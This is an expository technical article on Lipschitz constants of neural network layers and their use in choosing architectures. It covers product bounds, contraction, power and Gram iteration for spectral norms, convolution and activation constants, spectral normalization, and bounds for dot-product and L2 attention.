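# Lipschitz constants of neural network layers as a criterion for choosing architectures

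## What a Lipschitz constant says about a layer and a stack

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3, two inputs one unit apart produce outputs at most three units apart. A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Deep networks stack dozens or hundreds of layers, and looped networks run one block of layers repeatedly, so a slight stretch in each layer can compound into an enormous one. Designers estimate the constants of individual layers and combine them, often before training, to judge whether the whole stack could stretch distances too much.

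### Definition

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a way of measuring length. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, reserve the name for the smallest such number. Any larger number that provably satisfies the inequality is a Lipschitz bound. Exact constants are hard to compute for whole networks, so most published figures are bounds, and a bound can sit far above the constant. A function with constant at most 1 is nonexpansive. A map from a space to itself with constant strictly below 1 is a contraction.

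A linear layer computes Wx + b. The b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a vector. In the Euclidean norm, this factor is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), taken from *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026), has a spectral norm of about 5.16. If length instead means the largest coordinate in absolute value, the constant is 5.9. If the first coordinate is divided by 100 before taking the largest, the constant drops to 0.95. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) routinely uses weighted norms of this kind. The same layer can therefore expand distances in the first two norms but contracts them in the third, though converting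 the third guarantee back to the original coordinates can weaken it by a factor of up to 100. Because the constant depends on the norm, the two need to be reported together; below, the norm is Euclidean unless another is named.

The Lipschitz constant of f can also be found from its derivatives. The Jacobian of f at a point is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and it describes how f stretches a tiny neighbourhood of that point. On a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm (strictly, the supremum), as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. This holds because f stretches no part of the straight line from x to y by more than that norm, and convexity ensures that the line stays inside the domain. The equality can fail on other domains. For example, a function equal to 0 on one interval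 and 1 on a separate interval has derivative zero everywhere it exists, but its Lipschitz constant is positive. Kinks in f matter little, because a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere.

Restricting the inputs to a region gives a local Lipschitz constant, and the term also covers the Jacobian norm at a single point. The hyperbolic tangent, a common activation function, has global constant 1, reached at zero, but for inputs above 2 its constant is about 0.07. Squaring a number has no finite global constant, but between −r and r its constant is 2r. Dot-product attention, which a transformer uses to mix information between the words of a text, also lacks a global constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as Luo and colleagues note. Enlarging the region never lowers the local constant, as *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) sets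 out. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses Jacobian norms at actual data points as lower bounds on the true constant and builds an upper bound from the layers.

### Combining layers

Two rules bound the Lipschitz constant of a stack using the constants of its layers. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then applying f and then g gives a function with constant at most L₁L₂, because f stretches the gap between two inputs by at most a factor of L₁ and g stretches the resulting gap by at most a factor of L₂. Adding the outputs of f and g gives a function with constant at most L₁ + L₂, because the gap between two sums cannot exceed the sum of the gaps. For a plain chain of layers, the first rule gives an upper bound equal to the product of all the layers' constants, called the product bound or the trivial bound. The addition rule applies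 wherever paths merge, as in a residual connection, which adds a block's output to its input.

Both rules give only upper bounds. Gouk and colleagues (2018) warn in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that multiplying the smallest constant of each layer may not give the smallest constant of the stack. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has constant 2 and the product bound is 4. But together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The rule for addition can also overestimate. The functions x and −x each have constant 1, which gives a bound of 2, but their sum is always zero and so has constant 0.

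Small differences in the layers' Lipschitz constants compound with depth. Fifty layers with constant 1.1 can amplify a difference between inputs by a factor of at most 1.1⁵⁰, about 117. Fifty layers with constant 0.9 shrink any difference to at most 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, of its original size. For the product bound to guarantee that fifty layers never more than double a difference, the geometric mean of their constants must be at most about 1.014.

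A layer with a constant below 1 shrinks every change to its input, whereas a constant above 1 only allows growth in some direction for some inputs, and the next layer may well undo that growth. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, found the same asymmetry in recurrent networks, which apply one weight matrix at every step of a sequence. A small enough matrix guarantees that the training signal dies out. The signal can explode only if the matrix is large, but a large matrix doesn't guarantee that it will.

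### Repeating one block

When a network applies the same map F repeatedly and F has a Lipschitz constant ρ below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem (1922) guarantees that F has exactly one fixed point, a state x* with F(x*) = x*, and that repeated application converges to it from every starting state. The theorem holds for any contraction of a complete space into itself, and the space of all lists of n real numbers is complete. After k steps, the distance to x* is at most ρᵏ times the starting distance. There cannot be two fixed points, because F would have to move them closer together while leaving both in place.

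A nonexpansive map may have no fixed point, and even if it has one, applying the map repeatedly may not converge to it. The map that adds 1 to a number has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and no fixed point. A rotation has a fixed point at its centre, but applying it repeatedly keeps every other point circling the centre at the same distance.

Davydov and Bullo list other useful properties of contracting systems. The effect of the starting state decays exponentially, the system tolerates disturbances, and under known conditions a system built from contracting parts also contracts. If a loop receives the same input at every iteration, and its Lipschitz constant is ρ with respect to its state and M with respect to the input, then changing the input by δ moves the fixed point by at most Mδ/(1 − ρ). This bound is 10Mδ at ρ = 0.9 and 100Mδ at ρ = 0.99, so a loop that barely contracts can still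 be very sensitive to its input.

A loop will settle if each step contracts Euclidean length, but it can also settle without that contraction, as the matrix A above shows. Its spectral norm, 5.16, is the most it can stretch a vector in one step. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue, is 0.9 and sets the long-run growth rate under repeated application. If a disturbance of size 1 starts in the second coordinate, the first coordinate is 5 after one step and peaks at about 19 at the ninth and tenth steps. It then decays to about 1.4 after fifty steps and 0.015 after a hundred. The product bound on growth over fifty steps is more than 10^35.

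The spectral radius never exceeds the spectral norm, and a wide gap between them means that a perturbation grows before it decays. Buehlmaier measured this gap in small looped transformers with random weights. In one group of loops that settled, the Jacobian at the settled state had an average spectral norm of 1.88 and an average spectral radius of 0.84.

Testing the spectral radius instead of the norm works only for one linear map repeated, or for small disturbances near a fixed point. Suppose a stack alternates A with its transpose. Every layer has spectral radius 0.9, yet each pair of layers can stretch a vector by a factor of 26.6, and the growth compounds with every added pair. The norm of a product of different matrices is at most the product of their norms, but their spectral radii give no such bound. The recurrent-network condition above has the same problem. Pascanu and his co-authors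 state it in terms of the largest eigenvalue, but their proof for nonlinear networks multiplies norms, so it needs the largest singular value, and *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) states the condition with that value.

### Four things called stability

Work on network design uses "stable" to mean at least four things: activations (the numbers passed between layers) stay bounded, gradients stay bounded, small input changes cause only small output changes, or applying a block repeatedly converges. A Lipschitz bound helps establish some of these properties more than others.

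A small Lipschitz constant L means low sensitivity by definition, since an input change of size ε moves the output by at most Lε. Any finite L therefore guarantees something, but a bound of a million is too loose to be useful.

Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss, a score of the network's errors. The backward computation multiplies this gradient by the transposes of the same Jacobians. A matrix and its transpose have equal spectral norms, so a Lipschitz bound on the layers above a given point also limits how much the gradient can grow on its way down to that point. The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of this backward gradient and the layer's input, so bounding it requires bounded activations too. These bounds prevent gradients from exploding but not from vanishing.

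For activations, the inequality gives ‖f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(0)‖ + L‖x‖, which bounds the output of a single pass when the inputs are bounded. Repeating a layer indefinitely can still make the activations grow without limit, as with f(x) = x + 1, where L = 1. If L < 1, the repeated states stay bounded and converge to a point within ‖f(0)‖/(1 − L) of the origin. Bounded activations do not imply a small Lipschitz constant or small gradients. The function tanh(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its Lipschitz constant is 1000, and its gradient reaches that value at x = 0.

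Convergence is the most demanding of the four. A Lipschitz bound proves convergence only for a block that feeds back into itself, and only when the bound is below 1 in some norm. Bounded states are not enough to guarantee it. The architecture of Buehlmaier's loops keeps their states bounded, but one or two of every ten random initialisations had not settled after 20,000 iterations.

### Testing before training, and the cost of too much contraction

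A designer has to choose a network's depth, weight scale and normalization placement before training. Large training runs are expensive, so a test that needs only the architecture and its initial weights would be useful. Such tests can work. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated which initial settings would let a 60-layer transformer train, then trained it from two initialisations in each predicted regime. The models failed to learn in the regimes where the theory predicted failure. The theory tracks how similar the representations of different tokens (words or pieces of words) become with depth, which is a typical-case quantity rather than a worst-case bound.

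*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) studies the averaged Jacobian norm, which is closer to a Lipschitz estimate. In its theory, the norm grows as a power of depth in a standard transformer that normalizes activations before each block. When tanh-like functions replace the normalization, the norm grows much faster, as a stretched exponential. Alekseev uses this difference to explain why the tanh-like designs need more careful tuning.

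Training changes the weights, so the initial estimate can go out of date. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, followed Pythia, a family of open language models, through training. Each layer began to stretch disturbances more, while the directions that consecutive layers stretch became less aligned. In two small models, the growth rate through the whole stack settled within the first 3% of training, but the per-layer rates kept rising. A product of layer constants would have wrongly suggested that the whole stack was becoming less stable. A designer who wants a guarantee that still holds after training has to enforce it throughout, for instance by clipping the singular values of the weights after every update.

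Lowering the Lipschitz constants has a drawback, because a network has to keep different inputs apart. *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Haber and Ruthotto, 2017) passes three two-dimensional points through ten identical layers, each of which adds 0.1 tanh(Ky) to the current point y, and compares three matrices K. When both eigenvalues of K are 2, the points move far apart, including two that started close together. When both are −2, all three points move towards the origin and the differences between them shrink. When K is a rotation matrix, the distances between the points persist. The second case is stable by most definitions but nearly useless for learning, because small changes to the weights have no noticeable effect on the output, so the gradients vanish. A final rescaling could repair shrinkage that was equal in all directions, but not rank collapse, in which attention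 layers map all tokens to nearly the same representation, because rescaling leaves the tokens just as alike.

*Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) defines a recurrent network as stable if its state update is a contraction. Miller and Hardt prove that a stable model's gradients cannot explode, but also that it cannot have long-term memory, since each step shrinks the effect of earlier inputs. They then retrained ordinary models under constraints meant to enforce stability. Simple recurrent networks performed almost as well as before, and slightly better on one language task. Long short-term memory networks, which use gates to retain information, did about as well on music but got worse at predicting words, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 95.7 to 113.2. This comparison probably overstates the harm from enforcing stability, because Miller and Hardt tuned the settings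 for the unconstrained models and did not retune them, and they describe their condition for the gated networks as fairly restrictive.

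## Linear, convolutional and activation layers

The bound for a stack of layers is the product of the constants of its individual layers, so an error in one constant carries through to the whole bound. A dense layer, which connects every input to every output, is the simplest case because its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest singular value. Computing all the singular values of an m × m matrix takes on the order of m³ operations, which is too slow to repeat at every training step, so most methods compute only the largest, usually by power iteration.

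### Power iteration

Power iteration starts by multiplying a vector of length 1, usually a random one, by the weight matrix W. The length of the result is the first estimate of the spectral norm. The next round multiplies the result by the transpose of W, rescales it to length 1 and applies W again. In each round, the component along the direction that W stretches most grows by a factor of σ₁², the square of the largest singular value. The other components grow by smaller factors, so that direction comes to dominate.

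Let W be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Power iteration starting from (1, 0) first computes W(1, 0) = (2, 0), whose length gives 2 as the first estimate of the spectral norm. Multiplying by the transpose and rescaling gives (0.894, 0.447), which W maps to (2.236, 0.447), so the second estimate is 2.280. The third is 2.288, which matches the true spectral norm to three decimals. Convergence is fast here because the second singular value, σ₂ = 0.874, is far below the first. According to Luo and colleagues, the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to (σ₂/σ₁)^T, so a matrix whose top two singular values are nearly equal can need many steps.

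Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of W as the length of Wv for some unit vector v. The spectral norm is the largest such length, so the estimate approaches it from below, and stopping early gives an underestimate, which can't serve as a certified upper bound. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) measured the shortfall on 100 random matrices of size 2000 × 1000. It averaged 3.3% after 10 steps, 0.14% after 100 and 0.0002% after 1,000. These errors compound in a deep network. If the estimate for each of fifty layers were 3.3% too low, their product would be about a fifth of the true one.

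### Upper bounds from the entries

Some norms can be computed directly from the entries of the matrix. In the example, the largest row sum of absolute values is 3, the largest column sum is 2, and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is √6, about 2.449. The row sum is the exact Lipschitz constant when length means the largest absolute coordinate, and the column sum is exact when length means the sum of the absolute coordinates. Neither is a safe upper bound on the Euclidean constant. The column sum is too low here, and the row sum would be too low for the transposed matrix, because transposing swaps the two sums but doesn't change the spectral norm.

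A linear layer's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. The Frobenius norm is an upper bound on this constant, since its square is the sum of all the squared singular values. The bound can be very loose. For a 1000 × 1000 rotation matrix, whose singular values are all 1, the Frobenius norm is about 31.6.

Gram iteration, the method that Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, sharpens the Frobenius norm. It replaces W with WᵀW, whose singular values are the squares of the originals, and takes the square root of the new Frobenius norm. Another squaring calls for a fourth root, and so on. For the example matrix, the bounds run 2.449, 2.300, 2.2884, against a true value of 2.2882. After t squarings the result is

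(σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(t+1).

The sum includes σ₁ᵖ, so in exact arithmetic the result cannot fall below σ₁. If the matrix has r nonzero singular values, the result is at most r^(1/p) times σ₁, which is 1.0034 times σ₁ for r = 1000 and ten squarings. On the random matrices, the actual error after ten squarings was 0.0007%, and the calculation took 1.8 milliseconds, compared with about 10 milliseconds for 100 steps of power iteration. However, Gram iteration needs the whole matrix, while power iteration needs only a way to multiply by it.

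Work on transformers often uses a rescaled spectral norm, the RMS-to-RMS norm, which measures vectors by the root mean square of their coordinates (the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates). For a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, it equals the spectral norm times √(d_in/d_out). A layer that copies one number into four outputs has a spectral norm of 2 but an RMS-to-RMS norm of 1, because the typical size of a coordinate has not changed. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) states its bounds for dense networks in this norm. In a chain of layers, the intermediate widths cancel, so the product bounds on the Lipschitz constant in the two norms differ only by a factor of the square root of the first width divided by the last.

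### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The operation is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is again the spectral norm of a matrix, but this matrix is much larger than the kernel. With 64 input and 64 output channels (numbers per pixel), a 3 × 3 kernel has 36,864 weights. For a 32 × 32 image, the corresponding matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns.

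A common shortcut for estimating a convolution's Lipschitz constant is to reshape the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and take its spectral norm. Miyato and colleagues used this shortcut in 2018, and Delattre and colleagues call it a loose proxy. The reshaped matrix maps one k × k patch of the image to one output pixel, but the patches overlap, so each input pixel affects up to k² outputs. The convolution's true norm can therefore be up to k times the reshaped norm. It is never smaller than the reshaped norm, because the image could be blank outside a single patch. A 3 × 3 blurring kernel with every weight equal to 1/9 reaches the upper limit. Its reshaped norm is 1/3, but its Lipschitz constant is 1, because it leaves a uniform image unchanged (if the edges wrap around).

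Power iteration estimates a convolutional layer's Lipschitz constant without using the shortcut or building the huge matrix. It applies the convolution, then its transpose, which is another convolution with the kernel flipped and the input and output channels swapped. The computation required rises steeply with image and kernel size, and the estimate is still too low.

The spectral norm of a convolution can be computed exactly when the padding is circular, meaning that the image wraps around so that its left edge adjoins its right. The Fourier transform splits the image into a sum of waves, and the convolution acts on each wave separately. With one channel, it multiplies each wave by a number, and the spectral norm is the largest of these numbers in absolute value. The one-dimensional kernel (1, −1), for example, sends a constant signal to zero but doubles one that alternates between 1 and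 −1, so its norm is 2. With several channels, each of the n² frequencies of an n × n image has its own small matrix, and the norm of the layer is the largest of the spectral norms of these matrices.

Delattre and colleagues found that computing those norms by full singular value decomposition took 2.8 to 18 seconds per layer on ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Gram iteration on the same small matrices took one to two milliseconds and gave the same norms to within 0.01. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) stores the Fourier coefficients as the layer's weights, so computing the exact norm takes almost no extra work.

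Most image networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns that treating such layers as circular can cause large errors, as can a stride above 1, which skips positions. In ResNet18 the padding made little difference. At the widest gap, the circular norm was 17.60 and a 100-step power iteration with zero padding gave 17.5. The gap generally grows with kernel size and shrinks with image size. For one layer, however, the circular value was 4.39 and the power iteration gave 4.41. Since power iteration does not overestimate the norm, the circular value was apparently too low to bound the zero-padded layer, although the paper describes its bound as always above the reference.

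A follow-up, *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024), repairs this in two ways. It multiplies the circular bound by a correction factor, which is close to 1 when the image is much larger than the kernel. It also extends Gram iteration to zero padding by repeatedly convolving the kernel with itself. On random 3 × 3 kernels small enough for the full matrix to fit in memory, six steps of this extended Gram iteration gave the most accurate results, while 100 steps of power iteration still underestimated the true norm.

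Modest errors in single layers become enormous when the layer bounds are multiplied across a network. The 2023 paper also tested a bound from Singla and colleagues (2021), which takes the smallest of four norms from different reshapings of the kernel, and a closed formula from Araujo and colleagues (2021). For ResNet18's first layer, whose norm is 15.9, the first gave 28.9 and the second 22.3. Multiplied over all of ResNet18, the first bound was about 88 times the power-iteration reference and the second about 3 × 10¹⁰ times, whereas Gram iteration was 1.47 times. For the 152-layer version, the ratios were roughly 84,000, 10⁹⁶ and 1.9. These ratios measure only how much the estimators disagree, not whether multiplying the layer norms is itself too pessimistic.

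### Catching a faulty layer

An underestimate of a layer's Lipschitz constant cannot prove that the layer is nonexpansive, but it can disprove it, since a single unit vector with an output longer than 1 is a counterexample. The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach et al., 2024) uses power iteration this way to test ECO, a published convolution designed to give every layer a constant of exactly 1. The published code did not produce such layers, at least in the paper's architecture, and the paper leaves ECO out of its main comparison.

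A second test does not need the weights. It runs a batch of inputs through the network and computes, at each layer, the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean. A nonexpansive layer f cannot increase this number. If μ is the mean of the layer's inputs, each output is at least as close to f(μ) as its input was to μ. Measuring from the outputs' own mean instead of f(μ) cannot increase the average squared distance, because the mean minimizes it. The number rose in the ECO network, so at least one layer was not nonexpansive. Passing the test would have proved little, since a batch may miss the directions that a layer stretches, but the test is a quick way to find bugs.

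### Activation functions and pooling

Most activation functions act on each coordinate separately, so their Lipschitz constant is their steepest slope. Luo and colleagues derive the values below, except the last, which follows from the slope.

| Function | Lipschitz constant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max(0, x) | 1 | The slope is 0 or 1 |
| tanh | 1 | The slope is 1 − tanh²(x), largest at x = 0 |
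| Sigmoid, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 1/4 | The slope is s(1 − s), largest when s = 1/2 |
| Softplus, log(1 + eˣ) | 1 | The slope is the sigmoid, which approaches 1 |
| Swish, x·s(x) | about 1.100 | The slope peaks at x ≈ 2.40 |
| GELU, x·Φ(x), where Φ is the normal distribution function | about 1.129 | The slope peaks at x = √2 |
| Squared ReLU, max(0, x)² | none | The slope is 2x for positive x, which has no limit |

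GELU and Swish have Lipschitz constants above 1 because both lie below the line y = x for positive inputs and approach it for large ones, so their slope must exceed 1 somewhere. The excess is small, but fifty GELU layers multiply the product bound by about 430. Older tables can list much looser bounds. Virmaux and Scaman listed 1 for the sigmoid, which is valid but four times too large, and this overstates the product for fifty sigmoid layers by a factor of about 10³⁰.

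Squared ReLU, like plain squaring, has a finite Lipschitz constant only on a bounded range, so a designer who wants a global bound has to replace it. Newhouse and colleagues replaced it with GELU divided by 1.1289 in a small language model.

Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising each small window as one number. Averaging over non-overlapping k × k windows has a Lipschitz constant of 1/k. Taking the maximum of each window instead has a constant of 1, because the maximum never changes by more than the largest change inside the window. Windows usually don't overlap, but Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer give the image classifier AlexNet as an exception in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024). When windows overlap, one pixel can be the maximum of several of them. Delattre and colleagues bound the constant by the greatest number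 of windows that share a pixel, which is 4 for 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart. In the Euclidean norm, the bound can be lowered to the square root of that number, here 2, because each pixel's squared difference is counted at most four times.

### Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for training image generators, divides a layer's weight matrix W by its spectral norm σ₁, so that the layer's Lipschitz constant becomes exactly 1. Multiplying the result by c sets the constant to c. A common variant divides only when the norm exceeds 1.

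Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value shrinks all its singular values, including those that were already small. In the example matrix, they fall from 2.288 and 0.874 to 1 and 0.382. Delattre and colleagues point out that this can shrink gradients and make training harder. Orthogonal and rescaled layers aim to reduce the shrinking of gradients, and some weight caps for transformers lower only the singular values above a threshold.

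The weights change little from one update to the next, so software can store the last vector from power iteration and resume from it, which avoids the slow work of recomputing σ₁ from scratch. Prach and colleagues note that one step per update is then enough. This works well for training but does not give a certificate, because dividing by an underestimate leaves the norm above 1. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) normalizes convolutions with either the exact Fourier norm or five steps of power iteration, and states that both keep the norm at or below 1. Five steps can't guarantee that, and the margin of one millionth in the divisor covers only a tiny error. Dividing by the Gram bound avoids the problem but makes the constant very slightly less than 1.

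The estimator's errors also affect the trained weights when a designer penalises large norms instead of dividing by them. Delattre and colleagues trained ResNet18 on small images with a penalty on any convolution whose estimated norm exceeded 1. With Gram iteration, every layer's norm finished at 1. The four-reshapings bound, computed with ten steps of power iteration, let some norms reach 1.1, while the closed formula overestimated the norms, which pushed some well below 1. One pass through the training data took 11 seconds without a penalty, 32 with Gram iteration and 6,750 with the exact Fourier method.

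## Attention and normalization layers

A dense or convolutional layer multiplies its input by weights that stay fixed after training, so a single spectral norm bounds its sensitivity for every input. Self-attention, which mixes information between the tokens in a transformer, computes its mixing weights from the input, so its sensitivity varies with the input. The standard version has no finite Lipschitz constant. The normalization layers used with it have finite constants, but these are usually far too large to be informative.

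### Dot-product attention

The input is a sequence of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, each a list of d numbers. Three trained matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The score sᵢⱼ is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by the square root of the query's length. The softmax function converts the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to 1,

Pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)),

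and output i is the average of all the values with these weights. Most transformers run several such units, called heads, side by side and combine their outputs. Below, V is the value matrix of one head, and A combines its query and key matrices with the division, so that sᵢⱼ = xⱼᵀAxᵢ. Distances between inputs are taken over all the tokens together.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer is not Lipschitz, in the Euclidean norm or any other p-norm. A case with three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number, let A and V equal 1, and let the tokens be 0, t and −t. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives each token a weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. If the first token moves to a small positive number δ, its scores become roughly 0, δt and −δt, and weight shifts from −t to t. The shift is proportional to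 t, and so is the distance between the values that it trades off, so the effect on the output grows as t². The exact derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is the variance of the tokens plus 1/3:

2t²/3 + 1/3.

The slope is 1 at t = 1, 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every t. The steep stretch is short because the output is an average that stays between −t and t. At t = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 raises the output to about 5.8, and moving it to 1 raises the output almost to 10.

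Adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not remove the problem. Kim et al. warn that the problem could destabilise training when some tokens are close to zero and others are large.

### The softmax constant

The softmax on its own has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2 in every p-norm. Its Jacobian is diag(P) − PPᵀ, where P is the vector of output weights. In row i, the diagonal entry is Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) and the absolute values of the other entries add up to the same amount, so the row sum is 2Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), which is at most 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so its column sums have the same bound. As described in the previous section, the largest row sum gives the constant in the ∞-norm and the largest column sum gives the constant in the 1-norm. A standard interpolation inequality extends the bound to every p-norm in between, including the Euclidean norm. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025)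 gives this proof and shows that the bound cannot be improved. In the Euclidean norm, the local constant approaches 1/2 as two of the output weights each approach 1/2.

Many earlier papers used 1 as the Lipschitz constant of softmax, which is valid but loose, and one from 2022 gave 1/4, which is too small to be a bound. When Nair perturbed attention scores in GPT-2, an early language model, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.4999, so trained models can come close to the bound of 1/2. Replacing 1 with 1/2 can at best halve the bound for one attention layer, but over fifty layers it could lower the product of the layers' bounds by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

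Softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1/2 limits how much the attention weights change when the scores change. It doesn't make attention as a whole Lipschitz, because the scores are products of tokens and the weights then multiply values that can be arbitrarily large.

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

If every token has norm at most R, the Lipschitz constant is finite. Much recent theory accepts this restriction. For example, *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) covers transformers only for sequences of limited length with tokens from a bounded set. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the restriction matters little in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite. The constant may still be too large to use, however. Kim and his co-authors also point out that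 the region of possible inputs to each layer depends on the weights of the layers before it.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved an explicit bound for one head on n tokens of length at most R:

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

The bound grows as the square of the radius and the square root of the sequence length. For masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the 4n + 1 in the bound becomes n + 1. For multi-head attention, the bound is the sum of the heads' bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix.

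The Lipschitz constant can actually grow with √n. Suppose that a large share of the tokens give nearly all their weight to one token. Moving that token by δ moves all of those outputs by about δ, so the combined Euclidean change is about δ√n. Castin et al. derived from this a lower bound of √(n − 1)/2 when V is the identity and n is below about exp(2R²γ), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. In trained GPT-2 and BERT, R²γ was between roughly 100 and 1,000, so every realistic sequence is short enough for the bound to apply.

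"Tight" here refers to the rate of growth with n, and the bound can still be far too large. With ‖V‖ = 1, ‖A‖R² = 100 and 1,000 tokens, the upper bound is about 11,000, while the lower bound is at most about 32. The dependence on R is harder to determine. Some inputs, such as the tokens 0, t and −t, have local constants that grow as R², but they are exceptional. For almost every arrangement of tokens, scaling all of them up eventually makes each token put all its attention weight on a single token, and the local constant settles at or below ‖V‖√n, whatever the radius. Moving the first token in the example from 0 to t/100 reduces the derivative at t = 100 from 6,667 to practically zero. A bound for the whole ball must also cover the exceptions and the inputs near them.

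Castin and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on the sequence length n, ‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²)exp(2‖A‖R²). It is smaller than the √n bound only when n is exponential in R², which is far longer than any real text. Dividing the layer's output by this bound would give one divisor for all lengths, but it would shrink the output to almost nothing. When the length is fixed, as in image transformers, Castin and colleagues suggest dividing by the √n bound instead.

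They also measured local constants on real text, using power iteration on the Jacobian, for sequences of 2 to 100 tokens. In BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2, the constants grew roughly as n^(1/4), so a sequence sixteen times longer had a constant about twice as large, compared with four times as large in the worst case. Artificial inputs built from the theory did produce √n growth. Their token vectors had about the same norm as those from real text for BERT, but more than three times the norm for the random GPT-2. In the trained GPT-2, growth could exceed √n. This doesn't contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed maximum token norm R, because token norms in that model seemed to vary with sequence length.

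### A bound that uses the attention weights

The bounds above use only the sizes of the tokens and the weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the Jacobian at a particular input X, the matrix whose rows are the tokens, and include the attention weights that the layer computes there:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · m).

Here P is the full matrix of attention weights, and m is the largest softmax Jacobian norm among its rows. This norm is 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight equally, 1/n when the weight is uniform, and 0 when one token has all the weight. Attention concentrated almost entirely on one token is therefore insensitive to small changes in the scores. Yudin and his co-authors also give a quick estimate of the norm, p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest weights in the row. In a large image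 transformer, this estimate exceeded the true value by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the formula 2p₁(1 − p₁).

The three-token example at t = 10 shows how far the bounds differ.

| Quantity | Inputs covered | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | The tokens 0, 10 and −10 | 67 |
| Bound from the attention weights | The tokens 0, 10 and −10 | 134 |
| Bound with √n | Any three tokens of size at most 10 | 625 |
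| Bound without n | Any number of tokens of size at most 10 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

The bound from the attention weights can be larger than other bounds. Because ‖X‖² can be as large as nR², the bound can grow in proportion to n instead of √n when two tokens split the weight in some row. Yudin and colleagues nevertheless found it tighter than earlier bounds on the image transformers they tested, where m was usually small. The bound holds only at the input where it is computed, so a guarantee for a region needs its largest value over that region.

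### L2 attention

Kim et al. proposed L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance, so that token i's score for token j is proportional to −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖². A token's weight then falls exponentially with squared distance, which more than offsets the larger values of distant tokens. In the three-token example, the first token's scores become 0, −t² and −t². The derivative, which grew without limit under dot products, now peaks at about 1.65 near t = 1.35 and falls back toward 1 as t grows.

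To be Lipschitz, the layer needs equal query and key matrices as well as the changed score, since otherwise a token's query can lie far from its own key. With equal matrices and one extra fixed multiplication in each head, the proven Euclidean bound for n tokens grows as √n log n, and the bound in the largest-coordinate norm grows only as log n. For one head with 1,000 tokens, queries of length 64 and weight matrices of norm 1, the Euclidean bound is about 74, however large the token vectors are. For the largest-coordinate norm, a numerical search over one-dimensional inputs found constants below the bound that grew at nearly the same rate.

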